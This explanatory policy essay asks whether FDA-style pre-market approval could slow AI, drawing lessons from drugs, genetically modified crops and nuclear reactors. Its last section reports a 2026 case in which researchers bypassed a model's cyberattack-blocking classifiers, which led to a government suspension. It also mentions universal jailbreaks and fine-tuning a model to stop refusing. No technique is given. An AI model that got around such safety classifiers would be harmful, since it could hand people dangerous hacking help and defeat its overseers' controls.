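# Whether pre-market approval can slow AI and other general-purpose software

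## What pre-market approval is and what slowing AI would mean

Pre-market approval bars a firm from releasing a product until a regulator has judged the results of required tests and agreed to the release. Governments apply it to new medicines, genetically modified crops and nuclear reactors, and in all three fields it has kept products from users for years. The best-known approval regulator is the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), so people who want the same rule for artificial intelligence usually ask for "an FDA for AI". Most of the argument over that proposal is about whether the rule would be a good idea. Whether it would slow AI is a separate question, and people can agree on the answer even if they disagree about whether AI should slow down.

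### Testing joined to a veto

*An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) describes approval as two powers held by one regulator. The regulator can require a firm to run tests before taking a further step, such as selling a product, and can then allow or forbid that step based on the results. The veto gives the regulator influence over how firms test, because a firm that tests badly can't sell its product, and the test results give the regulator grounds for using the veto. Firms also test more than they would by choice, because the regulator usually wants stronger evidence than they would need to satisfy themselves. Approval depends on conditions, such as measurable risks, that drugs meet more easily than the most advanced AI does.

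Approval also requires an applicant and a gate. The applicant is the person or firm that must submit the product and that the state can punish for releasing it without approval. The gate is the point where someone can stop an unapproved product, such as a pharmacy, a border, or a company's servers. The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) attributes most of the FDA's strength to the fact that a drug company cannot market a drug to physicians without the agency's consent.

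Registration, notification and self-assessment resemble pre-market approval, but none of them requires a regulator's consent. Under registration, a firm tells the state that it or its product exists. Under notification, it hands over information, sometimes including test results, and then goes ahead. President Biden's 2023 executive order, which President Trump revoked in 2025, required developers of certain large models to report some of their test results but not to get an official's approval. The voluntary US review of 2026 is also formally a kind of notification, since it gives officials no authority to block a launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026). However, Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, already calls it "de facto" licensing. Under self-assessment, a firm checks its own product against a standard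 and declares that it conforms. The European Union's AI Act requires this kind of check before release for most of the uses it classes as high-risk, which is a real hurdle even though no regulator weighs the evidence.

Under liability law, a firm can release a product without prior approval, and people harmed by it can sue. In *An FDA for Algorithms*, the lawyer Andrew Tutt (2016) doubted that this would be enough for complex software. He argued that courts would struggle to define negligence by an algorithm, trace a harm back to it, and divide the blame among the people who wrote the code, supplied the data and used the system. Regulators can also act after release by ordering a recall or imposing a fine. US drug law began this way in 1906, when Congress let federal officials remove bad drugs from the market. Congress added review before sale only in 1938. The AI Now Institute finds that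 a regulator's leverage drops sharply once a product is on sale. Until then, the firm must comply before it can earn anything from the product, but afterwards a rich company can treat fines as a cost of doing business.

### Where the delay comes from

Tests take time, review takes time, and some products never arrive because the process costs too much for anyone to submit them.

The tests that come before an agency's decision are usually a larger burden than its review, and Carpenter and Ezell identify them as the main burden of approval. For example, one of Tutt's sample standards for a self-driving car is a fatal accident rate below 1.13 per 100 million miles, shown with 95 percent confidence. Suppose the test fleet has no fatal accidents. If the true rate were exactly 1.13, the chance of seeing none over *m* hundred million miles would be e^(−1.13*m*). That chance falls to 5 percent when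 *m* reaches about 2.65, so the fleet has to drive about 265 million miles. A thousand cars covering 100,000 miles a year each would need more than two and a half years, however many officials the agency hired. A single fatal accident would raise the distance to about 420 million miles.

Testing counts as delay only if the firm would otherwise have skipped it, though. Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, told senators in May 2023 that it had spent more than six months evaluating its GPT-4 model before releasing it that March (Senate Judiciary Committee, *Oversight of A.I.*, 2024). No law required it to do so. A rule requiring six months of the same tests would have barely delayed GPT-4's release.

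Review begins when the applicant submits its file. Officials read it, ask for more information, and wait for answers. How long this takes depends on how many reviewers there are and how stubborn they are. The FDA held up the sedative thalidomide for about a year after its American manufacturer applied in 1960, because the evidence did not support the company's claims. During that year, doctors abroad discovered that the drug caused severe birth defects. A government can shorten review by spending more money or setting a deadline, but it then risks approving a drug as harmful as thalidomide. Trials are much harder to shorten in these ways.

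Products that firms never submit are the hardest part of the delay to see. Nobody can count the projects abandoned at the planning stage, because they leave no file with the regulator. Javorsky, in *We Need An FDA For Artificial Intelligence*, supports approval for AI but concedes that the FDA's process prices many small and medium-sized companies out of drug development, leaving them to sell themselves to a large firm or find one to invest. Javorsky also reports that the number of new drugs approved per billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation, fell roughly eightyfold between 1950 and 2010. Approval is probably not the only cause, since researchers probably found the easier drugs first, and no one can cleanly separate the two effects. But if even a modest part of the fall comes from regulation, the drugs that never reached the FDA may matter more than the months that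 successful ones spent waiting there.

### Release, spread and capability

"Slowing AI" can mean delaying a product's first release outside the company that made it. It can also mean slowing adoption, so that fewer people and firms start using the product in a given year. Or it can mean slowing the growth of capability, which is what the best existing systems can do, whether or not anyone outside has access to them. Slowing one of these may not slow the others. GPT-4 had its capabilities more than six months before the public could use it. ChatGPT reached an estimated 100 million users about two months after its release, as Javorsky notes. A rule that delayed that release by six months might not have changed how quickly people adopted it afterward.

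Pre-market approval directly controls a product's first release and affects its later spread mainly through conditions on its use. In Tutt's example, a regulator approves a cruise-control algorithm only for highways, with penalties for using it elsewhere. Customers may also be slow to adopt a product for reasons unrelated to regulation, such as the cost of retraining staff.

The effect on capability is much less certain. Suppose a regulator holds every new model for six months while the developer carries on building the next one. If C(*t*) is the capability of the developer's best model at time *t*, and D is the delay, then the public has C(*t* − D). Users are always six months behind, but the models they get improve as fast each year as they would have without the delay. For capability to grow more slowly, the delay has to reduce some input to the next model.

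Pre-market approval might slow the development of new models. A developer that cannot sell a model has less revenue to spend on training another, and investors may put in less if they expect long waits. Developers also learn from release. Altman told the senators that OpenAI releases imperfect systems partly so that they have "contact with reality", which shows the company what to fix. How strong these effects are is an empirical question. Drugs are a poor guide to the answer because an AI developer can use an unreleased model internally to help design the next one, which a drug company does not do with last year's molecule.

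A government could also require approval earlier. Carpenter and Ezell discuss requiring permission for a large training run, or for operating the data center where it takes place. That would constrain capability directly, at least within the country that imposed it. The R Street Institute, which opposes licensing, predicts in *The Problem with AI Licensing & an "FDA for Algorithms"* that formal sign-off would slow updates and that developers would look to innovate in other jurisdictions. If that is right, a national rule could delay releases at home but do little to slow the growth of capability worldwide.

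### General-purpose and software-like technologies

Two properties of AI make pre-market approval awkward to apply to it. Considering them separately helps because older technologies have had one without the other.

AI is a general-purpose technology. The usual definition, given by the economists Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg in 1995, is a technology that spreads to most sectors of the economy, keeps improving, and prompts further inventions in the fields that use it. Electricity is the standard example. It lit homes, moved trams and drove factory machines, and generators and motors grew cheaper and better for decades. It also prompted changes in factory design. Manufacturers who had run every machine by belts from one steam engine gave each machine its own motor, then rearranged their factories to suit.

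Regulators have trouble with general-purpose products because the maker cannot list a product's uses in advance. Customers will think of most of them later. A drug company, by contrast, applies to sell a drug for a named condition, which determines the tests. The R Street Institute points out that the United States has never had a regulator for general-purpose technologies such as software or computers, and has instead supervised particular applications, such as medical devices. The country therefore has little experience with approving general-purpose technologies, though this does not show that such approval is impossible.

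AI is also software-like. A technology is software-like when a copy costs almost nothing to make, when the maker can change the product remotely after people have started using it, and when it reaches users over a network. Electricity is general-purpose but not software-like, because every new customer needed a wire and the utility had to build power stations to supply them. Pills are not software-like either, because somebody has to manufacture and ship each dose. AI firms, by contrast, send out new versions weekly or even daily, according to the R Street Institute. AI does not fit the definition perfectly, though. Copying a model is nearly free, but running one takes computer chips and electricity, and the largest models need a great deal of both.

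### From training run to product

To train an AI model, a developer runs a very large amount of text, images or other data through a program that adjusts billions of numbers, a little at a time, until the program's outputs fit the data well. Training a frontier model, which is a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability of its time, occupies a data center full of specialized chips. The adjusted numbers are called the model weights, and they make up a file that anyone with access to it can copy.

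The next stage is fine-tuning, further training that changes an existing model's behavior for a small fraction of the original cost. Developers use it to make a model follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Anyone else who has the weights can also fine-tune the model. A hospital might adapt a model to its own style of medical notes, while someone else might train it to stop refusing harmful requests.

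The developer then decides how to release the model. A hosted model's weights stay on the developer's servers, and users send requests to it there. The developer can watch for abuse, and can quickly change the model or switch it off. If the developer instead publishes the weights, making it an open-weight model, anyone with suitable hardware can run and alter their own copy, and the developer cannot take those copies back. Weights can also get out without the developer releasing them, because an unreleased model is a working file that a thief could run. A drug that fails its trials, Carpenter and Ezell observe, sits on a shelf, where there is little risk of anyone seizing it for other uses.

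Most people use a model through a product that another firm has built on it, such as a customer-service agent or a program for searching legal documents. These firms can change what the model can do without changing its weights. A few weeks after OpenAI let ChatGPT connect to outside services in 2023, an independent programmer released Auto-GPT, open-source software that gave language models access to the internet and to source code. The psychologist and AI researcher Gary Marcus told the Senate that Auto-GPT frightened him. Firms that build on a model make choices that affect safety but often know less about the model than its developer does, so it is not obvious whether they or the developer should apply for approval.

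### Where the idea of an FDA for AI came from

Tutt, then a US Department of Justice lawyer writing in a personal capacity, made the first full case in an article that appeared online in March 2016 and in a law journal the following year. The article proposed a federal agency that would leave most algorithms alone, set standards or require disclosure for others, and keep the most dangerous off the market until their makers had shown them to be safe and effective for their intended use. The idea stayed mostly among academics until the Senate hearing of May 2023, two months after the release of GPT-4. Marcus asked the senators for a safety review like the FDA's before "widespread deployment", and Altman asked for an agency to license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities", with the power to take the license away. Both proposals were versions of model approval, in which a regulator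 judges a general-purpose model before release, regardless of its use. Altman's also covered development. Christina Montgomery of IBM instead wanted rules for particular uses, which is closer to sector approval, in which a regulator judges a product for one regulated use such as medical diagnosis or driving. By May 2025, however, Altman was telling senators that requiring AI systems to be vetted before release would be "disastrous" for the industry, according to Tech Policy Press' *Sam Altman Testifies at US Senate Hearing on AI Competitiveness*.

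## How approval delayed drugs, genetically modified crops and nuclear reactors

The FDA, which Gary Marcus held up to senators as a model, got most of its power in 1962. Congress had required approval before sale since 1938, but the older law required companies to show only that a new drug was safe, and it gave the FDA just 60 days to reject the drug. If the agency did nothing, the company could start selling. Officials could extend the deadline by declaring an application incomplete, which is how they held up thalidomide. By the end of the 1950s a review took about seven months on average, but companies were still bringing more than 50 new drugs a year to the American market.

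Congress rewrote the law in 1962, after thalidomide. According to Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas (1978), in *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation*, companies had to submit scientific evidence that a drug worked, and the FDA gained authority over experiments on people as well as over sales. Congress also ended automatic approval, so a drug could no longer go on sale just because the FDA had not acted on it.

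### Ten years from first trial to pharmacy

A drug company starts with laboratory and animal tests. It then sends the FDA the results, along with the drug's chemistry, its manufacturing plans and a plan for human trials. The company can begin testing on people 30 days later unless the FDA orders it to wait, according to *How Compounding Pharmacies Fill Critical Gaps in Pediatric Drug Development Processes*.

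*What is the impact of patient recruitment on offshoring of clinical trials?* gives the usual size of each trial phase. Phase I checks safety in 100 people or fewer, usually healthy volunteers. Phase II tries the drug on 100 to 500 patients with the disease. Phase III usually involves thousands of patients and measures whether the benefits outweigh the risks. The 1962 law led the FDA to expect two well-controlled trials showing that a drug works. *Analysis of US Food and Drug Administration new drug and biologic approvals* (Seoane-Vazquez, Rodriguez-Monguio and Powers, 2024) notes that since 1997 the FDA has been able to accept one trial plus "confirmatory evidence" instead.

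The applicant is the company that submits the results, even if another firm discovered the molecule. The FDA decides whether to approve a drug, but it is mostly others who keep unapproved drugs from patients. Pharmacies don't stock them and hospitals don't order them. Carpenter and Ezell also describe health insurers as an unofficial regulator, because insurers pay only for drugs on their lists and only when the patient uses a recognized provider.

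Drugs developed between 2011 and 2020 took about 10.5 years to get from the start of phase I to approval, according to *Valuation of Medical Innovation in Orphan Diseases*. Phases I, II and III took 2.3, 3.6 and 3.3 years, and the regulator's decision took 1.3 years, about an eighth of the total. The other nine years aren't all regulatory delay, since companies would have run some of the trials anyway. Measuring the delay caused by approval requires an estimate of what companies would have done if it weren't required.

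### Peltzman's count of missing drugs

The economist Sam Peltzman made the best-known attempt in 1973, in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*. In his model, when people fill more prescriptions and spend more on doctors, companies bring out more new drugs some time later. Peltzman fitted the model to the years from 1948 to 1962 and used it to predict how many new drugs would have appeared afterwards under the old law. He attributed the gap between the prediction and the actual number to the 1962 amendments.

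From 1951 to 1962, companies introduced an average of 42 drugs a year containing a chemical that nobody had marketed before. From 1963 to 1970, the average was 16. New combinations and duplicates of existing drugs fell more steeply, from 298 a year to 94. Peltzman concluded that the amendments accounted for the entire fall in new chemicals.

The main objection is that his model includes demand but not the supply of discoveries, so it counts the effects of anything else that changed around 1962 as effects of the law. Researchers may have already found the easier drugs. Better toxicology may have led companies to run longer and more expensive tests whatever the law required. Thalidomide itself frightened doctors and manufacturers. The economist Stanley Lebergott argued that companies would have pursued fewer adventurous drugs even "if the entire FDA staff had gone fishing".

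FDA officials at first argued instead that the missing drugs were mostly unimportant. The evidence for this is weak. Peltzman looked at ratings by three groups of medical experts and found that fewer than 10 percent of new drugs were ineffective, both before and after 1962. Sales figures also weaken the claim. Drugs introduced between 1957 and 1961 made up 20 percent of prescription drug sales at the end of that period, while those introduced between 1967 and 1971 made up only 5.5 percent.

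Grabowski and colleagues tried to separate the effect of regulation from the other causes by using Britain as a control. British companies faced the same shortage of easy discoveries, the same advances in toxicology and, if anything, a worse shock from thalidomide. But Britain did not require formal proof that a drug worked until 1971. Between 1960–61 and 1966–70, the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell by a factor of about three in Britain and six in the United States.

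They then put the British decline into an equation for American research. In simplified form it reads

ln(*N*/*E*) = *a* + *bD* + *time trend*,

where *N* is the number of new drugs that American companies discovered and introduced in a year, *E* is their research spending about five years earlier, and *D* is 0 before the amendments and 1 afterwards. From 1960 the time trend follows the British decline of about 15 percent a year, so *b* picks up only the additional American fall. Its estimated value was −0.85. Since e^0.85 is about 2.3, the same research budget produced fewer than half as many drugs, and the average new drug cost 2.3 times as much.

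Replacing *D* with the length of FDA review, which rose from 7 months in 1962 to 27 months after 1967, gave a factor of 1.86. Across all versions of the estimate, the factor ranged from 1.8 to 2.3, which accounts for more than a third of the total rise in the cost of a new drug over the decade.

These figures are probably too low. Britain introduced its own safety reviews in 1963, and British companies developed many drugs for the American market, so regulation also caused some of the British decline. However, the British figures cover only two years before 1962, which makes the baseline less reliable. Peltzman was probably right that the law reduced the number of new drugs but overstated how much.

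Requiring approval can reduce the number of new drugs as well as delay them. If it doubles the cost of developing a drug and research budgets don't double too, fewer drugs arrive each year.

### What user fees could and could not speed up

By the late 1980s the FDA was short of money and had a backlog of applications. Drug companies were losing patent protection while they waited, so they supported a law that made them pay for faster reviews. Under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992, a company paid $100,000 to submit an application with clinical data. By 2016 the fee was more than $2.3 million, according to *U.S. Food and Drug Administration*, a review article for emergency physicians. In return the FDA agreed to act on 90 percent of standard applications within 12 months, later shortened to ten, and on 90 percent of priority applications within six.

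Drug reviews became much faster after the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992. Seoane-Vazquez and colleagues found that the median review took 26.6 months before the law, 12.9 months between 1992 and 2012, and 9.9 months after that. Some of this would have happened anyway, because approval times were already falling slowly before 1992. In *Assessing the Impacts of the Prescription Drug User Fee Acts* (2004), Berndt, Gottschalk and colleagues estimated that this trend alone would have cut the average from 24.2 months in 1991 to 20.4 months in 2002. The actual average in 2002 was 14.2 months, so the fees account for about six of the ten months saved.

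The fees worked mostly by paying for staff. Carpenter, Chernew and Smith (2003), in *Approval Times for New Drugs*, studied 843 applications and found that reviews became 3.3 months shorter for every 100 additional FDA employees. The amount of funding mattered much more than its source. The effect of extra staff can't stay that large indefinitely. Congress meant the fees to pay for roughly 600 more employees, which at that rate would have cut reviews by 20 months, but the median fell by only about 14 months between the first two periods.

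The FDA can also meet its deadline without approving a drug, by replying on time with a list of problems that the company must fix before applying again. Berndt and colleagues found that during the first five years of fees, only 14 percent of the standard drugs that eventually won approval were approved within 12 months.

Faster reviews did little to shorten the total time from first human trials to approval. Darrow, Avorn and Kesselheim (2020), in *FDA Approval and Regulation of Pharmaceuticals, 1983-2018*, found that review times fell from more than three years in 1983 to less than one in 2017, yet the time from the FDA's permission to start human trials until approval stayed at about eight years. Testing must therefore have lengthened by roughly as much as review shortened, perhaps because companies took on harder diseases or needed longer to recruit patients. In either case, governments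 could spend money to shorten review, but review was the smaller part of the delay.

Covid-19 vaccines are a major exception to these delays. American regulators authorized the first one in December 2020, about eleven months after scientists published the virus's genome. Companies overlapped their trial phases, governments paid for manufacturing before the results were in, and the disease was so common that large trials gathered enough cases within months. Hardly any of this applies to an ordinary drug. In *Peltzman Revisited*, Mulligan (2021) judges that the accelerated approval had unprecedented net benefits and that Peltzman's findings influenced the policy decisions behind it.

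The latest American attempt to speed up drug approval again focused on review. In June 2025 the FDA announced vouchers meant to cut review from 10 to 12 months to one or two for drugs that served national priorities. By November 2026, 12 of the 22 drugs with vouchers had won approval, several of them at least eight months early (McGovern, 2026, *FDA Reportedly Shelves Commissioner's National Priority Voucher Program*). Reuters reported that month that the agency had quietly shelved the program, but the health department denies this. The FDA also had more than 1,000 open jobs at the time, after a mass departure of staff the year before (Bilodeau, 2026, *The FDA has over 1k open jobs*). If staffing still matters as much as it did in the 1990s, reviews may slow again without any change in the law.

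### Crops and the European halt

American and European regulators have judged the same genetically modified seeds for three decades and reached very different results. A seed company submits an "event" for approval, which is a particular piece of DNA inserted at a particular place in a plant's genome. Breeders can cross an approved event into many local varieties. The company tests whether the plant has the same nutrients as its conventional relatives, whether the new protein is toxic or likely to cause allergies, and, in field trials, how the crop affects insects and neighboring plants.

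Three American agencies review genetically modified crops under a 1986 framework, which the Genetic Literacy Project, an advocacy site, describes as cobbled together. The Department of Agriculture decides whether the plant could become a pest. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) reviews plants that produce their own pesticide. The FDA advises on food safety in a consultation that is formally voluntary, though companies nearly always go through it. Once the Department of Agriculture and, where required, the EPA have cleared a crop, farmers can plant it like any other.

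In the European Union, a company applies for approval of a genetically engineered crop through a member state, and scientists assess the risk. Member states then vote on the crop, but they often fail to reach the required majority for or against it, which leaves the European Commission to decide. Smart, Blum and Wesseler, in *Trends in approval times for genetically engineered crops*, describe the European process as ending with a political decision and the American one with a decision by officials.

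The political step stopped working between 1998 and 2004. The EU left applications pending and approved no new genetically modified crops, although it had passed no law against them. Several governments, including France and Italy, announced in 1999 that they would block approvals until the EU had rules for labeling the crops and tracing them through the food supply. The United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the World Trade Organization, whose panel ruled in 2006 that the halt had caused undue delay. By then the EU had adopted the new rules and, in May 2004, approved a maize for import.

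More testing could not have shortened those six years. The companies had an identifiable product and results to show, but the governments disagreed about which risks mattered and whether consumers wanted the crops at all. BASF, the German chemical company, waited 13 years for approval of a modified potato. In January 2012, it announced that it was moving its plant science division to the United States. Policy Options' *Is Canada's agricultural regulatory system competitive?* (2017) attributes that decision partly to the wait.

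The American system also had unexplained delays. Smart, Blum and Wesseler found in *Genetically Engineered Crops’ Authorizations in the US and the EU* that US authorization times fell until 1998 and then rose, while European times were falling. *Withering on the Vine*, a report by the American consumer group CSPI, found that the time to get a US clearance doubled between 2000 and 2004, even though the number of products under review dropped by two-thirds. A shortage of reviewers, which explains much of the delay at the FDA, is a poor explanation for this increase.

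The usual figures for the total burden come from the industry. A 2011 survey found that discovering, developing and authorizing a new trait cost an average of $136 million and took 13.1 years. The consultancy Phillips McDougall collected the data from six large developers, according to ISAAA's *Getting a Biotech Crop to Market* (2011). Ontario Grain Farmer's *Putting a price on plant biotechnology* (2012) reports that the companies' trade association, CropLife International, led the study. A 2022 survey by another consultancy found that the time had grown to 16.5 years while the cost had fallen by $21 million, according to AgbioInvestor's *Time and Cost of New Agrochemical Product Discovery, Development and Registration*. AgroPages reports that the 2022 data came from four developers. One of them was Bayer, so Bayer's own publicity repeating the result (2023) is not independent confirmation.

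These companies want lighter regulation and supplied the numbers themselves. The totals also include years of laboratory work that no regulator required. But a trait took three years longer in the later survey and cost less, so more of the time was probably spent waiting.

Both surveys covered traits that companies had cleared for planting in two countries and for import in several more. Those import approvals are a large part of the delay, because American grain elevators mix the harvests of many farms and a crop that China or Europe hasn't approved can turn up in any cargo. The Swiss company Syngenta sold American farmers a modified maize that was legal to grow in the United States but not yet cleared for import by China. In late 2013 Chinese inspectors began turning ships away, and Syngenta later agreed to pay about $1.5 billion to farmers and grain companies who had lost money.

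Genetically modified varieties now cover more than 90 percent of American land planted with maize, soybeans and cotton, while EU farmers have grown commercially little besides one insect-resistant maize, approved in 1998 and planted mainly in Spain. Regulation explains only part of this difference. By 1999, European supermarkets had begun removing modified ingredients from their own-brand products because customers objected, which gave farmers less reason to plant modified crops.

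### Reactors and the cost of waiting

In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) reviews a reactor's design together with its site and the company that will run it. Under the original procedure, which dates from the 1950s, a utility first applied for a construction permit on the basis of a preliminary design, then applied for an operating license when the plant was nearly complete. The second application was a serious financial risk because the utility had already spent almost all the money. The Seabrook plant in New Hampshire was finished in 1986 but did not get its full-power license until 1990, and its main owner went bankrupt in the meantime. Neighboring Massachusetts caused most of the delay by refusing to take part in evacuation planning.

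In 1989 the NRC created an alternative, the combined license, which covers both construction and operation. The commission settles the main safety questions before construction begins, and inspectors later check that the finished plant matches the design. Companies can still choose the two-step route, and some developers of new designs prefer it because they can start building before settling every detail.

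The tests are mostly calculations backed by experiments on components. A full trial like those for drugs would be impossible. One NRC benchmark is less than one core-damage accident per 10,000 years of reactor operation. By the same arithmetic as for Tutt's self-driving cars, demonstrating that rate with 95 percent confidence would take about 30,000 years of operation without such an accident. The world's power reactors have run for about 20,000 years in total. Engineers instead estimate how often each pump, valve and backup generator fails, and combine those figures into a probability of core damage for the whole plant.

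Licensing was only one reason reactors took a long time to build. American electricity demand grew by about 7 percent a year until the 1973 oil crisis, then by less than half that rate. Utilities no longer needed all the plants they had ordered, so they canceled more than 100 of them, many before the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island led to stricter rules. Other utilities slowed construction on purpose. High interest rates made every delay more expensive. A utility that has borrowed $5 billion at 12 percent pays $600 million in interest for each additional year, whether the delay is due to licensing, a court case or a late shipment of pipes.

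The owners of the Vogtle plant in Georgia applied for a combined license for two new reactors in March 2008 and received it in February 2012. They expected to finish in 2016 and 2017, but the reactors entered service in 2023 and 2024. The license therefore took about four of the fifteen years between the application and the first reactor's opening. Most of the rest went to construction, which was hampered by an incomplete design, inexperienced suppliers and the 2017 bankruptcy of the main contractor, Westinghouse. A sister project in South Carolina received its license a few weeks after Vogtle, and its owners abandoned it in 2017 after spending about $9 billion.

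Regulation does cause some construction delay. The NRC requires far more documentation for a safety-related pipe than a gas plant would need, and builders must get permission for many changes to a licensed design. But Finland and France, which have their own regulators, had the same trouble at about the same time. Finland's Olkiluoto 3 reactor opened about 14 years late and France's Flamanville 3 about 12. Nobody has a comparison for reactors as clear as the British one for drugs, but the evidence fits a smaller role for licensing than its critics usually claim.

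The licensing part, at least, responds to politics. Congress passed the ADVANCE Act in 2024, which cut fees for applicants with new designs and told the NRC to work more efficiently. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the commission to decide applications for new reactors within 18 months. Reviews had already begun to speed up. NRC staff took almost three and a half years to review NuScale's first small reactor design, finishing in 2020. They approved a larger version in May 2025 after 22 months. The president's order came only six days before that approval, so it can't have caused the faster review, and reviewers already knew most of the design.

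TerraPower, a company founded by Bill Gates, is a better test because its sodium-cooled reactor in Wyoming is an unfamiliar type. The NRC planned to spend 27 months reviewing the construction permit application, but it finished the safety evaluation in 18 months, in December 2025, and issued the permit in March 2026. TerraPower still has to build the plant and obtain an operating license. As with drugs, a determined government has been able to cut months or even years from the review, but most of the wait is outside the review.

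### The conditions that made approval work

Carpenter and Ezell list six conditions that allow approval to work for drugs. Genetically modified crops and nuclear reactors also meet most of them.

The regulator needs an identifiable product. A drug molecule is the same in every trial and every pharmacy, so experience with thousands of patients is all evidence about the same product. A specific gene insertion in maize and a reactor design are nearly as well defined. The regulator also needs to know which firms to watch. Drug development is too expensive to go unnoticed, and a company that wants a patent has to claim its molecule publicly.

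The risks have to be measurable. Doctors know that many drugs strain the liver and how to detect the damage, and trials are large enough to estimate how often it happens. Reactor engineers have to calculate most of their risks instead of observing them, which has worked well enough for the NRC to reach decisions. The European crop halt suggests that measurable risks aren't always enough, since measuring a risk doesn't help much when governments disagree about whether it's the one that matters.

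Testing must also be observable. Drug trials take place in hospitals, where they are observed by doctors and statisticians, some of whom don't work for the company, and the FDA knows about each trial before it starts. Development and sale must be hard to hide. Some products, such as dietary supplements and home-grown cannabis, escape the approval process, but a company can't build a large business on a secret medicine. Carpenter and Ezell note that firms have little chance of building a dam or a nuclear reactor outside the rules either.

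Their last condition is an industry structure that supports the other conditions. Regulators can keep track of a limited number of firms, and professions such as medicine enforce many of the standards. Carpenter and Ezell suspect that approval may depend on an industry with only a few large firms, though they admit nobody has proved it. Drug companies also have a reason to stay on good terms with the FDA, because they earn most from their newest products and will soon submit another application.

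That incentive weakens once a drug is on sale. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs that the FDA approved in 2008, whose makers had promised 85 further studies. Five years later, the makers had fulfilled 26 of those promises.

Approval itself created some of these conditions. The category of "investigational new drug" exists because a law defined it, and companies have departments for dealing with the FDA because the FDA requires paperwork. An industry that doesn't yet meet them all may therefore still be able to have approval. Laws can create categories and paperwork fairly easily, but they have much less influence over how expensive a product is to copy. The three technologies differ widely in that expense. Each new reactor costs billions, while soybeans copy themselves, and some farmers have illegally planted saved seed for that reason.

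| | Drugs | Genetically modified crops | Nuclear reactors |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Product** | A molecule for a named condition | An inserted piece of DNA at a known place in the genome | A design at a particular site |
| **Applicant** | The sponsoring drug company | The seed developer | The utility or reactor developer |
| **Test** | Animal studies, then three phases of human trials | Composition, toxicity and allergy tests, and field trials | Safety calculations, component tests and inspections |
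| **Gate** | Pharmacies, hospitals and insurers | Seed sales, grain buyers and foreign ports | The building site and the loading of fuel |
| **Cost of copying** | Low per pill, but a copier needs a factory and its own approval | Very low, because seeds reproduce | Billions of dollars per reactor |

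## What happened when governments held back AI models

Three governments have held back general-purpose AI models, or tried to. China has required approval for public chatbots since 2023. India asked companies to get permission in March 2024 but dropped the request two weeks later. The United States has no approval rule for AI, but a government order in June 2026 led Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, to switch off its two newest models for everyone. Officials delayed an OpenAI model later that month. The American delays lasted only weeks, but they affected some of the most capable models of the time.

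### A voluntary 30-day preview

Before June 2026, US officials tested new models only if the developers agreed. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing office in the Commerce Department, had worked with Anthropic and OpenAI since 2024. It added Google, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). CAISI got early access to models but had no authority over their release. In April, Anthropic had announced Mythos, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company gave it only to selected institutions, which could then repair their systems before others had similar tools. By early May, the White House was considering a stronger government role, including clearing models before release.

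President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on June 2. Under the order, agencies must develop classified tests of AI models' hacking ability, and the director of the National Security Agency uses the results to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with "other trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, so the public may wait longer. An earlier draft had asked for 90 days. The order expressly does not authorize mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models.

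As written, this is a weak form of control. *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) points out that developers can decline to take part, that the criteria for covered models may prove narrow, and that the review may be too short to find the risks. The order also provided no new money. OpenAI said within days that it would comply (Dent, *OpenAI will let the US government review its AI models before release*, 2026). But the agencies had until August 1 to work out the procedure, and Anthropic released its next models a week after the order.

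### Eighteen days of export controls

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on June 9. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it to a small number of partners for defensive security work. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor each exchange and block anything resembling help with a cyberattack. An older model, Opus 4.8, answers the blocked requests instead. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Anthropic set the classifiers cautiously and accepted that they would block some legitimate work. US government officials, Britain's AI Security Institute and several private organizations took part in thousands of hours of attempts to break the safeguards before the launch, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access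 to Fable 5* (2026).

Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, then found a way around the safeguards. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) describes the next 24 hours as a scramble. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, took the finding to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. On Friday, June 12, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring a license to provide either model to any foreign person, anywhere in the world. Anthropic received the letter at 5:21 p.m. and had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to Quartz (2026).

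The letter barred only foreigners from using the models. But this included foreigners living in the United States, among them Anthropic's foreign employees, so blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough. An online account usually comes with an email address, a payment card and an approximate location, none of which proves citizenship. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality as people logged in, and the order took effect at once, so the company shut off both models for everyone.

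The government has not published its reasons. Anthropic says the letter gave no details and that officials described the problem only verbally. Their likely concern was that anyone who got past Fable's classifiers might reach abilities that Anthropic itself had judged too dangerous for general release. The company had also said that someone would probably find a universal jailbreak one day, a technique that unlocks many kinds of harmful behavior at once. Officials who heard of a bypass on short notice could not easily tell how much it unlocked. Peter Girnus, a cybersecurity researcher quoted in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026), argued that Anthropic had supplied the legal case itself by presenting its product as a munition.

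Anthropic replied that the bypass had exposed nothing special. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company gave the same tasks to other models, and that Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all found the software flaws that Amazon had reported. Amazon's report also included one piece of code showing how to exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tried, even its small Haiku 4.5, could produce an equivalent.

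Anthropic ran these comparisons itself and had an interest in the result. The comparisons also cover only the flaws in one report, so they don't show that Fable 5 without its classifiers would be as harmless as Haiku 4.5. But if the results are right, keeping Fable 5 offline did little to deny anyone those abilities, because GPT-5.5 and the other models stayed available throughout.

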